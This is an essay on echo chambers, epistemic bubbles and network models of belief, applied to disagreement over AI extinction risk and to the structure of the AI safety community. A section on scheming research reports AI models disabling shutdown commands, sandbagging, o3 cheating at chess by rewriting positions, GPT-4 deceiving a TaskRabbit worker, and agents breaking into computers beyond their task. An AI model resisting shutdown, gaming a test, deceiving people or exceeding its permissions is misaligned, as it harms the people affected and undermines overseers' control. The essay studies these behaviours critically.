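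The Cardiff piece answers that an echo chamber differs from a legitimate but exclusive community in its reason for distrusting others. Nguyen likewise says that echo chambers discredit outsiders merely for being outsiders, though he leaves this out of his formal definition. Napolitano's *Echo Chambers* describes the suspicious pattern as circular, with members distrusting a critic because she disagrees, then dismissing her disagreement because they distrust her. A useful test is whether an outsider can get a hearing without first agreeing. A researcher passes if she would read a stranger's well-run trial, but fails if she infers from its conclusion that it must have been badly run.

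The opposite difficulty arises when outsiders deserve distrust. Nguyen grants that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt, untrustworthy and out to undermine his true beliefs. A resistance group that shared this belief could meet all three conditions for an echo chamber and still be right. The definition could exclude such a group by requiring that the distrust be undeserved, but then we would have to find out how trustworthy the outsiders are before we could identify an echo chamber. Under either definition, calling a group an echo chamber gives no independent reason to think its beliefs are false.

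A third community reads its critics closely but has a ready explanation for their errors. It is not a bubble with respect to those critics, but whether it is an echo chamber depends on the explanation. "She has misread the second graph" responds to the critic's argument and anyone can check it, whereas "She can't face the truth" could be said of any critic. A community that worries about AI, or one that scoffs at the worry, could explain its critics' errors in either way.

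General explanations of why outsiders disagree are sometimes correct, as they were for the tobacco industry's scientists. It would therefore help to know whether outsiders' objections have ever changed the community's mind, and whether members are equally suspicious of allies with similar motives. It also matters who presents the criticism. Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air* (2025), imagine a woman who reads her opponents' strongest arguments in an article written to prepare her own side to answer them. An author who finds the arguments unconvincing may not present them well, so a well-read community can still miss the best case against its view.

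### Is an enclosed community bad in itself?

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology* (2021) that an echo chamber's structure is neutral and its content matters. She uses "echo chamber" broadly, so her argument also covers bubbles. She writes that when Donald Trump got his news only from Fox News, the problem was that the source was unreliable, not that he had only one source. In an earlier article, she argued that if a reader learns about climate change from a reputable scientist, also consulting a denier only adds a risk of false beliefs.

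Lackey also argues that agreement inside such a group has some value as evidence. People who share a report usually consider whether the source is reliable and watch for signs that the report is wrong. Suppose a member would share a true report 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent of the time. Her sharing a report then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. Ten members judging independently would multiply the odds by about 58. But if they judge reports by the same background beliefs, their errors are correlated, and their ten shares raise the odds by much less.

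Critics have also questioned the idea that one reliable source is enough. As Napolitano reports, Alex Worsnip argues that even trustworthy journalists tend to play down stories that are awkward for their own views, and that readers can detect this only by comparing outlets with different views. Ranalli and Malcom (2023), in *What’s so bad about echo chambers?*, add that knowledge involves more than true belief. A member of a closed community that accepts climate change is right about it but never develops reasons that could answer a serious critic. They conclude that echo chambers are bad for their members' thinking even when the beliefs they spread are true.

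*The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (Sheeks 2022) argues that it is never rational to stay in an epistemic bubble. Some bubbles may contain only true beliefs, but a member can't know that hers does without seriously considering the views it leaves out, and by doing so she leaves the bubble. She also can't check it once from outside and then stay in it permanently, because communities change. A community that is right about climate change may later add the false belief that everyone in rural southern Appalachia is an uneducated bigot.

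This conclusion is less demanding than it sounds, because Sheeks counts adding a new kind of source as leaving a bubble, and a person can leave without giving up any of her beliefs. Carey and Ventham accept that checking a bubble requires leaving it, at least temporarily, but reply that a good thinker doesn't need a justified opinion about every bubble she is in. People can also check some sources against events. Someone who listens to only one weather forecaster can still see whether it rains. Sheeks's argument is therefore strongest for beliefs that people can't check against events for a long time.

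Carey and Ventham's own objection is that the existing definitions, including Nguyen's, fit almost every group. They give three examples:

- A chemistry department requires certain beliefs about science, and students may say that a classmate who rejects them has fallen for clickbait videos.
- A local LGBT group treats anyone hostile to its basic values as an unreliable source.
- Customers at a corner shop laugh at a man who announces that money isn't real, and their laughter reinforces what they already believed.

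Carey and Ventham argue that people need such settings because a group that keeps reopening basic questions gets nothing done. In 1944 an American intelligence agency advised saboteurs to reopen decisions made at the previous meeting. Carey and Ventham would drop the term "echo chamber" and ask narrower questions, such as when it is right to trust someone.

The corner shop is a weak example. People who shop elsewhere also believe in money, and the customers don't distrust them, so there is no gap in trust between members and outsiders. The chemistry department is a better example, but its members' distrust is narrow. A chemist who dismisses a historian's views on chemistry will still believe her about history, whereas Limbaugh gave his listeners reason to think his opponents generally untrustworthy. Nguyen doesn't specify in his definition how broad the distrust must be. Requiring broad distrust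 would exclude many of the harmless groups, though it might not exclude the LGBT group, since Nguyen says that support for conversion therapy is enough for him to discredit someone on any social or moral topic.

### Voices that arrive but don't get through

Exposure to outside views may fail even when nobody has taught people to distrust outsiders. Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, points out that listeners need much shared background to understand even a simple remark. "There is milk in the fridge" may mean that there is enough fresh milk for a latte, or that a spill still needs cleaning up. People in the same bubble share much of this background, but strangers online often don't, and they have fewer chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding. Pollock concludes that people can expand their bubbles but never escape them.

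This complicates Nguyen's remedy for bubbles, because supplying a missing argument may do little good unless someone who knows both groups explains it. In network terms, the link exists and the listener trusts it, but the message is garbled, as in Mayo-Wilson's model of specialists who mishear one another. Pollock doesn't intend the point as a sharp criticism of Nguyen, and it is compatible with Nguyen's claim that echo chambers are harder to leave.

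Elzinga (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Audio Signal Processing*, argues that omission and distrust help sustain echo chambers but don't define them. Elzinga takes the central process to be the echo, in which people's beliefs come back to them through their network and grow stronger. Three friends who keep raising one another's confidence without new evidence, as could happen in Angere and Olsson's simulations, seem to fit this description even if they trust outsiders completely, though Nguyen's definition would exclude them. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the friends do have a separate problem that new contacts or more trust wouldn't necessarily solve, because they need to keep track of where their evidence came from.

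### Bubbles and echo chambers in the models

*Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (Bouwknegt, 2025) connects Nguyen's distinction to network epistemology. A network model can represent a bubble with missing links, because a bubble depends on who is linked to whom. An echo chamber depends on how far people trust what they hear from their contacts, so the model can represent it with links whose evidence people discount or treat as support for the opposite conclusion.

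Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in a claim, and outsiders who are right 80 per cent of the time independently tell her it is false. As in Laputa, she divides her odds by r / (1 − r) for each outsider's report, where r is how often she expects outsiders to be right.

| Her situation | After one outsider speaks | After three speak |
|---|---|---|
| No link to outsiders | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Link, and she trusts them (r = 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.04 |
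| Link, but she ignores them (r = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Link, and she reverses what they say (r = 0.3) | 0.84 | 0.97 |

A person with no link to outsiders and a person who ignores them end up with the same credence, so an observer can't tell the two apart by their beliefs alone. A new link to an outsider will change the first person's mind if she trusts that outsider, but it won't affect the second. If a person treats what outsiders say as evidence for the opposite, more links make her error worse.

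An observer also can't detect an echo chamber by recording only what people read. Nguyen discusses a study by Nelson and Webster, who found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites and spend comparable amounts of time there. This is evidence against bubbles, but it doesn't show which sources people trust. Bouwknegt finds that most empirical work on "echo chambers" also fails to measure trust, so there is little direct evidence of how common they are in Nguyen's sense. The experiments in which people didn't move away from sources they disliked suggest that complete reversal, at least, may be unusual.

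Bouwknegt uses the models to fill a gap in Nguyen's account, which explains how a blameless child could be caught in an echo chamber but explains less fully how sensible adults could be. Adults could be caught because they tend to trust like-minded people more, as happened in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, which contains no epistemic bubbles. Bouwknegt also describes a model by Madsen and colleagues, with up to 1,000 people, in which echo chambers became more likely as the network grew and people could search more of it for others like themselves. In a small network, people with extreme views often failed to find enough allies to become very confident. But the people in this model listen only to those whose beliefs are close to their own, so the model could equally represent an epistemic bubble. Bouwknegt acknowledges that such results are how-possibly explanations, which show that a process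 could produce echo chambers but not that it has.

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people who accept the better option also distrust the doubters as much as the doubters distrust them. Bouwknegt calls the mistaken camp an "echo chamber", but if a gap in trust between insiders and outsiders is enough to make a camp an echo chamber, both camps qualify.

The mapping mainly leaves out the deliberate teaching of distrust. People in O'Connor and Weatherall's model have no beliefs about why others are unreliable. Their distrust follows automatically from the distance between two credences, so a newcomer with no firm opinion would give some weight to both camps. In an echo chamber, members can teach her to distrust outsiders before she has any opinion on the subject. They can also warn her about a particular critic or argument. Nguyen thinks people probably set up echo chambers intentionally,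 or at least maintain them, because echo chambers help them gain and keep power. He offers the study of Limbaugh but no systematic evidence of how often this happens.

Laputa comes closer, but its members learn whom to distrust only from what others say about the claim itself. To represent Nguyen's process, a model would also need to let members tell one another whom to trust. A leader could then persuade a newcomer, before she had met any outsiders, that they are right only 30 per cent of the time. If her credence in the claim were 0.7, an outsider's denial would raise it to 0.84. Someone like Stevenson could raise her estimate of outsiders' reliability to 60 per cent, and the denial would then lower her credence from 0.7 to 0.61.

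## Do these models apply to a risk that cannot be tested?

The medical researchers in Zollman's model could have learned that the treatment they abandoned was better by trying it on more patients. No similar trial can settle whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, because no one would survive to record a result that confirmed it. Before applying the models to beliefs about AI risk, we need to know which models depend on trials.

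### What the bandit model takes for granted

In the bandit model, people can repeat a trial under the same conditions, as when a doctor gives a treatment to ten patients and then to ten more. AI developers instead release systems that differ from one another. Twenty harmless systems are good evidence about the next one only if it resembles them in the ways that determine whether it is dangerous, and people who fear advanced AI usually expect the danger to come from abilities that earlier systems lacked.

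People in the model also survive their failures. A doctor whose treatment fails can report the result and try another treatment, but nobody could do this after human extinction. Smaller AI accidents fit the model better because people can learn from them.

Everyone in the model interprets results the same way, so the same run of successes multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Researchers don't agree on how much their odds should change when an AI system lies during a test, which some see as a warning and others see as a program doing what its instructions implied.

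The model's last assumption is that people get evidence about an option only if they or their neighbours choose it. This is partly true of AI, but it affects false alarms and false confidence differently.

### False alarms and false confidence

Suppose a society must decide whether to build a new technology. If it is dangerous, it causes a disaster in 10 per cent of years, and if it is safe, it never does. People start with a credence of 0.5 that it is dangerous.

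If the society's members don't build the technology, they get no evidence and their credence stays at 0.5. A false alarm could therefore last forever, just as Zollman's researchers could permanently abandon the better treatment. The society would lose whatever benefits the technology would have brought.

If they build the technology, each year without a disaster multiplies their odds that it is dangerous by 0.9. Their credence falls to 0.26 after ten such years and 0.11 after twenty. They therefore grow less afraid if the technology is safe, but if it is dangerous, they will probably have a disaster within about a decade and can stop if they survive it.

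In the ordinary bandit model, people who overrate an option find out by using it. If the first disaster kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake this way. About 12 per cent of dangerous technologies of this kind would go twenty years without a disaster. Their users would have reasoned correctly throughout, and they would be most confident just before the disaster.

People who refrained from AI would probably learn more than this example suggests. A society that banned only the most powerful systems could still study weaker ones and work on the theory. This would give it some evidence about whether its fear was justified, though not the evidence it would get from building the banned systems.

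The people who fear advanced AI also don't decide alone whether anyone builds it. A company that shares their fear can hold back its own systems but not its rivals'. Evidence therefore arrives whatever the worried group believes, whereas doctors who have all abandoned a treatment get no new evidence about it. If someone starts with credence 0.9 that the technology in the example is dangerous, seeing other people use it for twenty years without incident should lower that credence to about 0.52.

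But she may reply that she never expected a disaster this early, because nobody has yet built a system capable of causing one. If her theory predicts quiet years until someone builds one as firmly as her opponents' theory does, the quiet years shouldn't change her credence. This reasoning is sound if she didn't adjust her theory afterwards, but it also means that she and her opponents need another kind of evidence to settle their disagreement.

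### Learning from painful results

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001), a paper in organisation theory, introduced the term "hot stove effect" for people's tendency to give up too early on options that hurt them. Anyone who repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't will become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. As in the bandit model, this happens because learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates (Denrell, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*).

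Suppose half of a new restaurant's meals are worth 10 points and half are worth 0, so the average is 5. A hundred people each eat there once. The fifty who got a bad meal never return, and their estimate stays at 0. The fifty who got a good meal go back, and half of them get a bad one, so twenty-five now estimate 5 and twenty-five estimate 10. The average estimate among all hundred is 3.75, which is below the true average of 5 even though nobody misremembered or misjudged a meal.

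Denrell and March found that people are less prone to this bias if they learn slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. But these people will also stick longer with options that really are bad. Stubborn scientists in Zollman's second model face a similar trade-off.

The effect could make a society too wary of AI after an early accident that most systems would not repeat. It explains less about the fear of extinction, which comes mainly from argument rather than experience. It also requires people to survive the bad experience, because if bad experiences were fatal, everyone left to give an opinion would have had only good ones.

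### Breakdowns that cost a great deal

Economists have a version of the bandit problem in which the bad news is a rare and expensive failure. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of lithium-ion batteries in aircraft. After these batteries were suspected of starting fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350.

In the simplest case, good equipment never breaks down and bad equipment does so at random, at an average rate of λ per year. Each breakdown costs its user h, while a safe alternative costs s per year. The users see one another's results and discount future costs at a rate r. No news is good news in this model, so they grow more confident as long as nothing happens. After one breakdown they know that the equipment is bad and switch for good. If N users cooperate, they should use the new equipment only while their credence that it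 is bad is below:

cutoff = (r + Nλ) × s / ((r × h + N × s) × λ)

Above the cutoff nobody uses the equipment, so nobody learns anything more about it. False alarms can last here too.

Suppose that s is 1, λ is 0.2 and r is 0.05. The table shows the cutoff for a single user.

| Cost of one breakdown (h) | Highest credence that the equipment is bad at which it is worth using |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
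| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

It makes sense to try equipment that is probably bad if a breakdown would do little harm, because the user can soon find out and switch. But even a small chance that the equipment is bad is enough reason to leave it alone if a breakdown would do severe harm. Someone can therefore oppose building advanced AI without thinking that a catastrophe is likely. An outsider who infers from a group's caution that its members must be nearly certain of disaster may be mistaken.

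In this model, people take more risk in a group than alone. With h at 10, five cooperating users should try the equipment up to a credence of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for a single user, because all five learn from a breakdown but only one of them bears the loss. Keller and Rady found that the presence of others encourages experimentation even when the users don't cooperate.

The harm from an AI catastrophe would spread more widely. If each breakdown imposed a loss of 10 on each of the five users, it would be worthwhile for all of them to use the equipment only if their credence were below 0.70. Having more users would then be a reason for caution, because each could cause a failure that harmed everyone.

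Extinction also removes the chance to switch after bad news, and that chance is what makes learning valuable in this model. If the only possible bad news is fatal, people who watch for it can do no better than people who decided in advance to use the equipment forever, because the watchers would change course only after a breakdown, when it would be too late. Years without a breakdown would still make them more confident, but they could find out in time that they should stop only from smaller failures or from evidence that didn't require them to run the risk.

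### What people can learn from having survived

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record of past catastrophes makes lethal risks look smaller than they are, because people can only look back on a history they survived. Their paper is mainly about natural risks such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

Suppose that half of a hundred planets like ours suffer a huge eruption in some period, and that only a tenth of those retain intelligent life. Five planets then have survivors who can find traces of an eruption, and fifty have observers with none to find. Of the 55 planets with observers, about 9 per cent had an eruption, although the true rate was 50 per cent. If observers used the average record of such planets to estimate the rate, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If such an eruption always killed everyone, no observers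 would find traces of one, so none could learn of the risk from the record.

Other researchers dispute that this is a bias, including Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses an analogy in which observers look at the colour of the sky. It argues that they can learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the colour that they couldn't already learn from the historical record. Observers who see a blue sky have had an unusual history on average, but it doesn't follow that each of them should correct her estimate of the risk.

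The dispute seems to depend on whether survival itself counts as evidence. Suppose someone on one of these planets finds no trace of an eruption and doesn't know whether the chance of one was 50 or 5 per cent. The probability of a quiet history is 50 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so finding one nearly halves her odds on the higher rate. But if she takes her survival for granted, those probabilities become about 91 and 99 per cent, and her odds barely change. The difference is the evidence from her survival, which is also more likely if eruptions are rare. If she counts both her survival and the quiet history as evidence, she doesn't need to correct her estimate further.

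On either view, we can learn little about AI risk from the past, because no one has yet lived alongside the kind of system that people fear. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly instead of relying on old craters. Likewise, AI researchers would learn more by examining the systems than by counting the years without a catastrophe.

### The parts that people can test

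The claim that AI could cause extinction combines several smaller claims. Researchers can safely test some of these, such as whether AI systems have dangerous skills, deceive people or go beyond their instructions.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that developers will build systems skilled enough to cause a catastrophe. If they do, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some of these systems will pursue goals nobody gave them, and if that happens, a 25 per cent chance that people will fail to stop them. Her credence in a catastrophe of this kind is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. If, after seeing test results, she lowered the second figure to 10 per cent, her credence would fall to 2 per cent, whereas raising that figure to 90 per cent would increase her credence to 18 per cent.

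Tests can therefore make a large difference without settling the whole question. The third figure is the hardest to test, because a safe experiment must use systems that people can stop. Results from today's systems may also be a poor guide to more capable ones, although the first two figures concern those systems.

The bandit model is useful again for these smaller questions, because researchers can repeat a test, survive a bad result and choose between methods of making systems safer. A close-knit field could drop a good method after a few discouraging results, as Zollman's researchers did. It could also stop funding a certain kind of test after deciding that the test finds nothing.

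### Signs of scheming, or instructions followed?

Much recent testing concerns what researchers call scheming, in which an AI system is "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Later the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He had hoped that Nim would master language, but the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field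 collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that implies the models have intentions. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing.

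To study "sandbagging", where a system hides its abilities, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this may show only that models follow instructions. Other researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, partway through, to allow themselves to be shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown command. But the models had conflicting instructions, and Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless subject. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it also learns that another is better, and people wouldn't see that as a threat to humanity.

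Summerfield and colleagues don't reject every result. When researchers had models play chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the pieces' positions in 74 per cent of games, and they accept that this was cheating. They also say that scheming is possible in principle and that they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. They also worry that a small, close-knit group writes most of these papers, a point that Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* takes up.

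A control condition helps readers judge how much a result should change their minds. Suppose a model disables its shutdown command. One researcher thinks this is 80 per cent likely if models are inclined to resist control and 20 per cent likely if they are merely confused by conflicting instructions. Another thinks it is 80 per cent likely either way. If both start with credence 0.5 that models resist control, the first rises to 0.8 and the second stays at 0.5. After three such results, if each treats them as independent, the first is at 0.98 and the second is still at 0.5. They have seen the same evidence, so more links between them won't bring them closer to agreement. A control experiment on a trivial subject, such as desserts, might, because it would show how often models waver when nothing is at stake.

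The comparison with apes is weaker for questions about safety. Whether Nim used language depended on why he made his signs. But an operator who needs to shut down a system has a problem if it doesn't stop, whatever the reason. The reason does affect the remedy, since clearer instructions would help a confused system but might not help one that resisted control. An experiment in an artificial scenario can also show that a behaviour is possible, though not how common it will be in ordinary use.

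AI developers and outside evaluators have since reported incidents as well as staged tests. By 2026 the incidents included cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into real organisations' computers without permission. This answers the objection that such behaviour might appear only in invented stories. It doesn't settle the argument about scheming, because some of the agents were taking security tests that required them to break into computers, and they may have misjudged where the task ended rather than knowingly ignored the limit. Either could cause the same damage, but the two explanations support different predictions about later systems.

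### Groups that see different parts of the world

People may also disagree because they see different evidence. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates this with two theories of burning. In the older theory, burning things release a substance called phlogiston and so should lose mass, while in the newer one they take up oxygen and should gain mass.

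Each of the 16 simulated people has a set of predictions under each of the two theories and a separate measure of how well the evidence supports that theory. In the simulation, the oxygen theory is correct. Eight people observe only the change in mass, which the two theories predict differently. The other eight observe only how much gas the burning material takes up, and both theories predict the same average for that.

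When the two groups exchanged only their predictions under each theory, those who observed mass came to favour oxygen, and those who observed gas came to favour phlogiston. The gas observers had no decisive evidence, but small differences in how precisely the theories predicted their measurements seem to have added up in phlogiston's favour. When people also told one another how well supported they thought each theory was, both groups favoured oxygen, even though these reports had little influence in each round. A person moved her own estimate of support only 2 per cent of the way towards the average in her network, and only a twentieth of that average came from the other group.

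In another experiment, the evidence changed from favouring phlogiston to favouring oxygen. Four people could see the change clearly and twenty could barely see it. The twenty switched to oxygen if the four told them which theory they favoured. If the four shared only their predictions, the twenty switched more slowly than if nobody had communicated. This may be because the borrowed predictions helped the old theory fit the new facts.

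Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose one group of engineers mostly sees ordinary products that work or fail harmlessly, while another mostly sees systems under tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Each group could describe what it sees accurately and still settle on a different theory of where AI is heading. If they exchanged only forecasts, each might adjust its own theory to fit the other's forecasts and fail to notice that the other's theory had predicted the results better. To find out, they would need to record each theory's predictions beforehand and then compare their accuracy.

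The simulations don't show that sharing support would always lead to the truth. Hallgren and colleagues gave everyone the same two theories, and nobody chose which experiments to run or reported results selectively. The better-informed group happened to have the strongest support for its theory. If a mistaken group had been equally confident, sharing support could have spread its error. Theories about extinction would also be harder to compare, because they may make the same predictions until very late.

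### Which kinds of error need trials?

Several of the processes in earlier sections depend on people being able to stop testing an option, but others need only conversation.

| Process | Does it need trials? |
|---|---|
| Dense links end a search too early | Yes. The error lasts because nobody tries the better option. |
| Conformity | Not always. People may stop testing an option, but they may also hide their opinions when they speak. |
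| Distrust of those who disagree | Not always. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model the doubters have stopped testing, but groups in Laputa can divide through talk alone. |
| Copying and averaging opinions | No. People can copy a guess or count it twice without testing anything. |
| Sorting into like-minded circles | No. People can do this with opinions or arguments. |
| Teaching members to distrust outsiders | No. It can work on any subject. |

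The Zollman effect is therefore a poor explanation for a mistaken belief that AI will cause extinction, or that it won't, because neither side has tried the dangerous option, seen an unlucky result and given up. Copying, conformity in speech and distrust are better candidates, since people who can't check a claim have to rely more on one another. These mechanisms could mislead people who dismiss the risk as easily as people who fear it.

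Some models do without trials, but Assaad and colleagues point out that most models of how opinions spread have no true answer built in, so they can show whether a group will agree or divide but not whether it will be right. Most also leave out people's reasons. Assaad and colleagues built a model that includes both, in which people pass on separate arguments of different strengths and the modeller knows which answer is true. This resembles the debate about AI risk more than a series of medical trials does. But the people in the model can work out how strongly each argument supports the claim, whereas people debating AI risk often disagree about this.

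## What is known about the communities that form beliefs about AI risk

Copying, conformity, distrust and sorting can mislead people about a risk that nobody can test. Whether this has happened in real communities depends on who works with whom, who pays the members, whose opinions they adopt and how they treat critics. Most of the evidence concerns people who fear an AI catastrophe, and researchers have looked much less closely at people who dismiss the danger.

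The fear that AI could cause human extinction spread largely through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and the publication Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them into the field, now called AI safety. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, took up the cause early and pays for much of the work. A separate field, AI ethics, studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as racial bias. Some of its members argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from work on those harms.

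### Who writes papers with whom

The largest measurement of the AI safety and AI ethics fields comes from Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45 per cent contained only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent both. They then linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

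AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly co-author with people in their own field. The study found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined two researchers in the same field. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent led to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. Out of every thousand links, about 469 joined two safety researchers, 362 joined two ethics researchers and 169 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have stayed within one field.

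Roytburg and Miller checked this against two kinds of random network. One kept the links but shuffled people's field labels, and the other kept each person's number of links but rewired them at random. The real network had more links within each field than either, and it took more steps to get from one field to the other. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one person from each field were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

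The labelling method probably produces part of this result. An author's label depends on the terms in their papers, and a joint paper counts towards every coauthor's label. Two students who write all their papers together will therefore always get the same label. For the same reason, someone with only safety papers cannot have a coauthor with only ethics papers. Every link between the fields must involve at least one person whose work contains both kinds of term, and such people make up 51 per cent of the authors analysed. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to the papers, so it can't show how much of the homophily comes from the labelling rule.

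Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics research depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between researchers in the two fields and counted how many passed through the authors with the most links.

| Authors with the most links | Share of chains, real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
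| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5 per cent of authors carry almost as many chains when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Their importance therefore comes mainly from the network as a whole, in which some people have far more co-authors than others, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. (The paper's abstract attributes the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the results count authors.)

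The study doesn't show whether AI safety is cut off from the rest of computer science, because Roytburg and Miller removed the other 96,000 or so papers before drawing the network. They also left out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much of the debate about extinction takes place. Nor did they measure anyone's beliefs, and a researcher who makes image-recognition software more reliable may count as a safety researcher without having any opinion about extinction.

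### Money, cities and friendships

Many ties in AI safety don't show up in a list of co-authors. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field as ethnographers, observing its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed and her colleagues worked, says in its project description that members of this community are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An ethnography can describe how people work and talk, but it can't show how much these habits changed what they believe.

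A 2025 article in Transformer covers personal and financial ties in more detail. Researchers and funders live and work in a handful of cities, including Berkeley and San Francisco, which are 13 miles apart. In the San Francisco area, nearly every safety researcher has close friends, colleagues or romantic partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with strong ties to effective altruism, had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

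METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of leading AI systems, is an example of how these ties overlap. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it also hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

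These details make it likely that the AI safety community is dense, since news and opinions can reach most of its members quickly, but nobody has counted the links between them. The people Transformer describes also have many ties to AI companies and, increasingly, to governments, so the community may be dense without being very insular. Academics often marry each other too, as the article points out, and people in many small fields all know one another.

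Members of the AI safety community have practical reasons to work and talk mainly with each other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told the publication Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The others were that they didn't know how to write such papers and that they were too busy.

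The money could also shape the field through the kind of selection Holman and Bruner describe, if worried donors favour methods that tend to find danger. Testing this would require comparing the proposals donors accepted with those they turned down, and checking what each kind of method tends to find. The grant sizes reported by Transformer show that donors have the power to select, but not how they use it.

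One possible case of convergence on error involves a research method, mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. In the interviews described below, it was among the kinds of research that most excited safety experts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to associated grant-makers. If he is right, scientists copied a fashionable method, as they do in Louis and Dubova's simulations. But around the same time, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its work on the method. At least one large group was therefore willing to reconsider a popular idea, which is easier when researchers can test it with experiments.

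### Deference to a few prominent people

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people in effective altruism were relying too much on Eliezer Yudkowsky's views about AI risk. Yudkowsky had begun to say in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought this was frightening people, partly through what he called "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who have themselves deferred.

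Suppose ten newcomers would each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent on their own. They all read a famous thinker who puts it at 99 per cent, and each moves a third of the way towards his estimate, to about 40 per cent. An eleventh newcomer then meets these ten thoughtful people, who all say 40 per cent. If she treats their estimates as independent, she will be much more worried than she should be, because all ten would have said 10 per cent if they hadn't read him.

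Garfinkel bases his case against deferring to Yudkowsky on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers building such an AI in a basement with little computing power, but progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data.

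Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a fuller record would look better. He also thinks that AI risk deserves very serious attention and that many experts besides Yudkowsky are worried. He later wrote that in a second version of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly.

A poor record of predictions is a reason to defer less to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that people defer to him too much. For that, Garfinkel relies on his impressions and some anecdotes. Similarly, four of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 said that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. One, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship". Another, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it, which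 would make the problem hard to measure by asking them.

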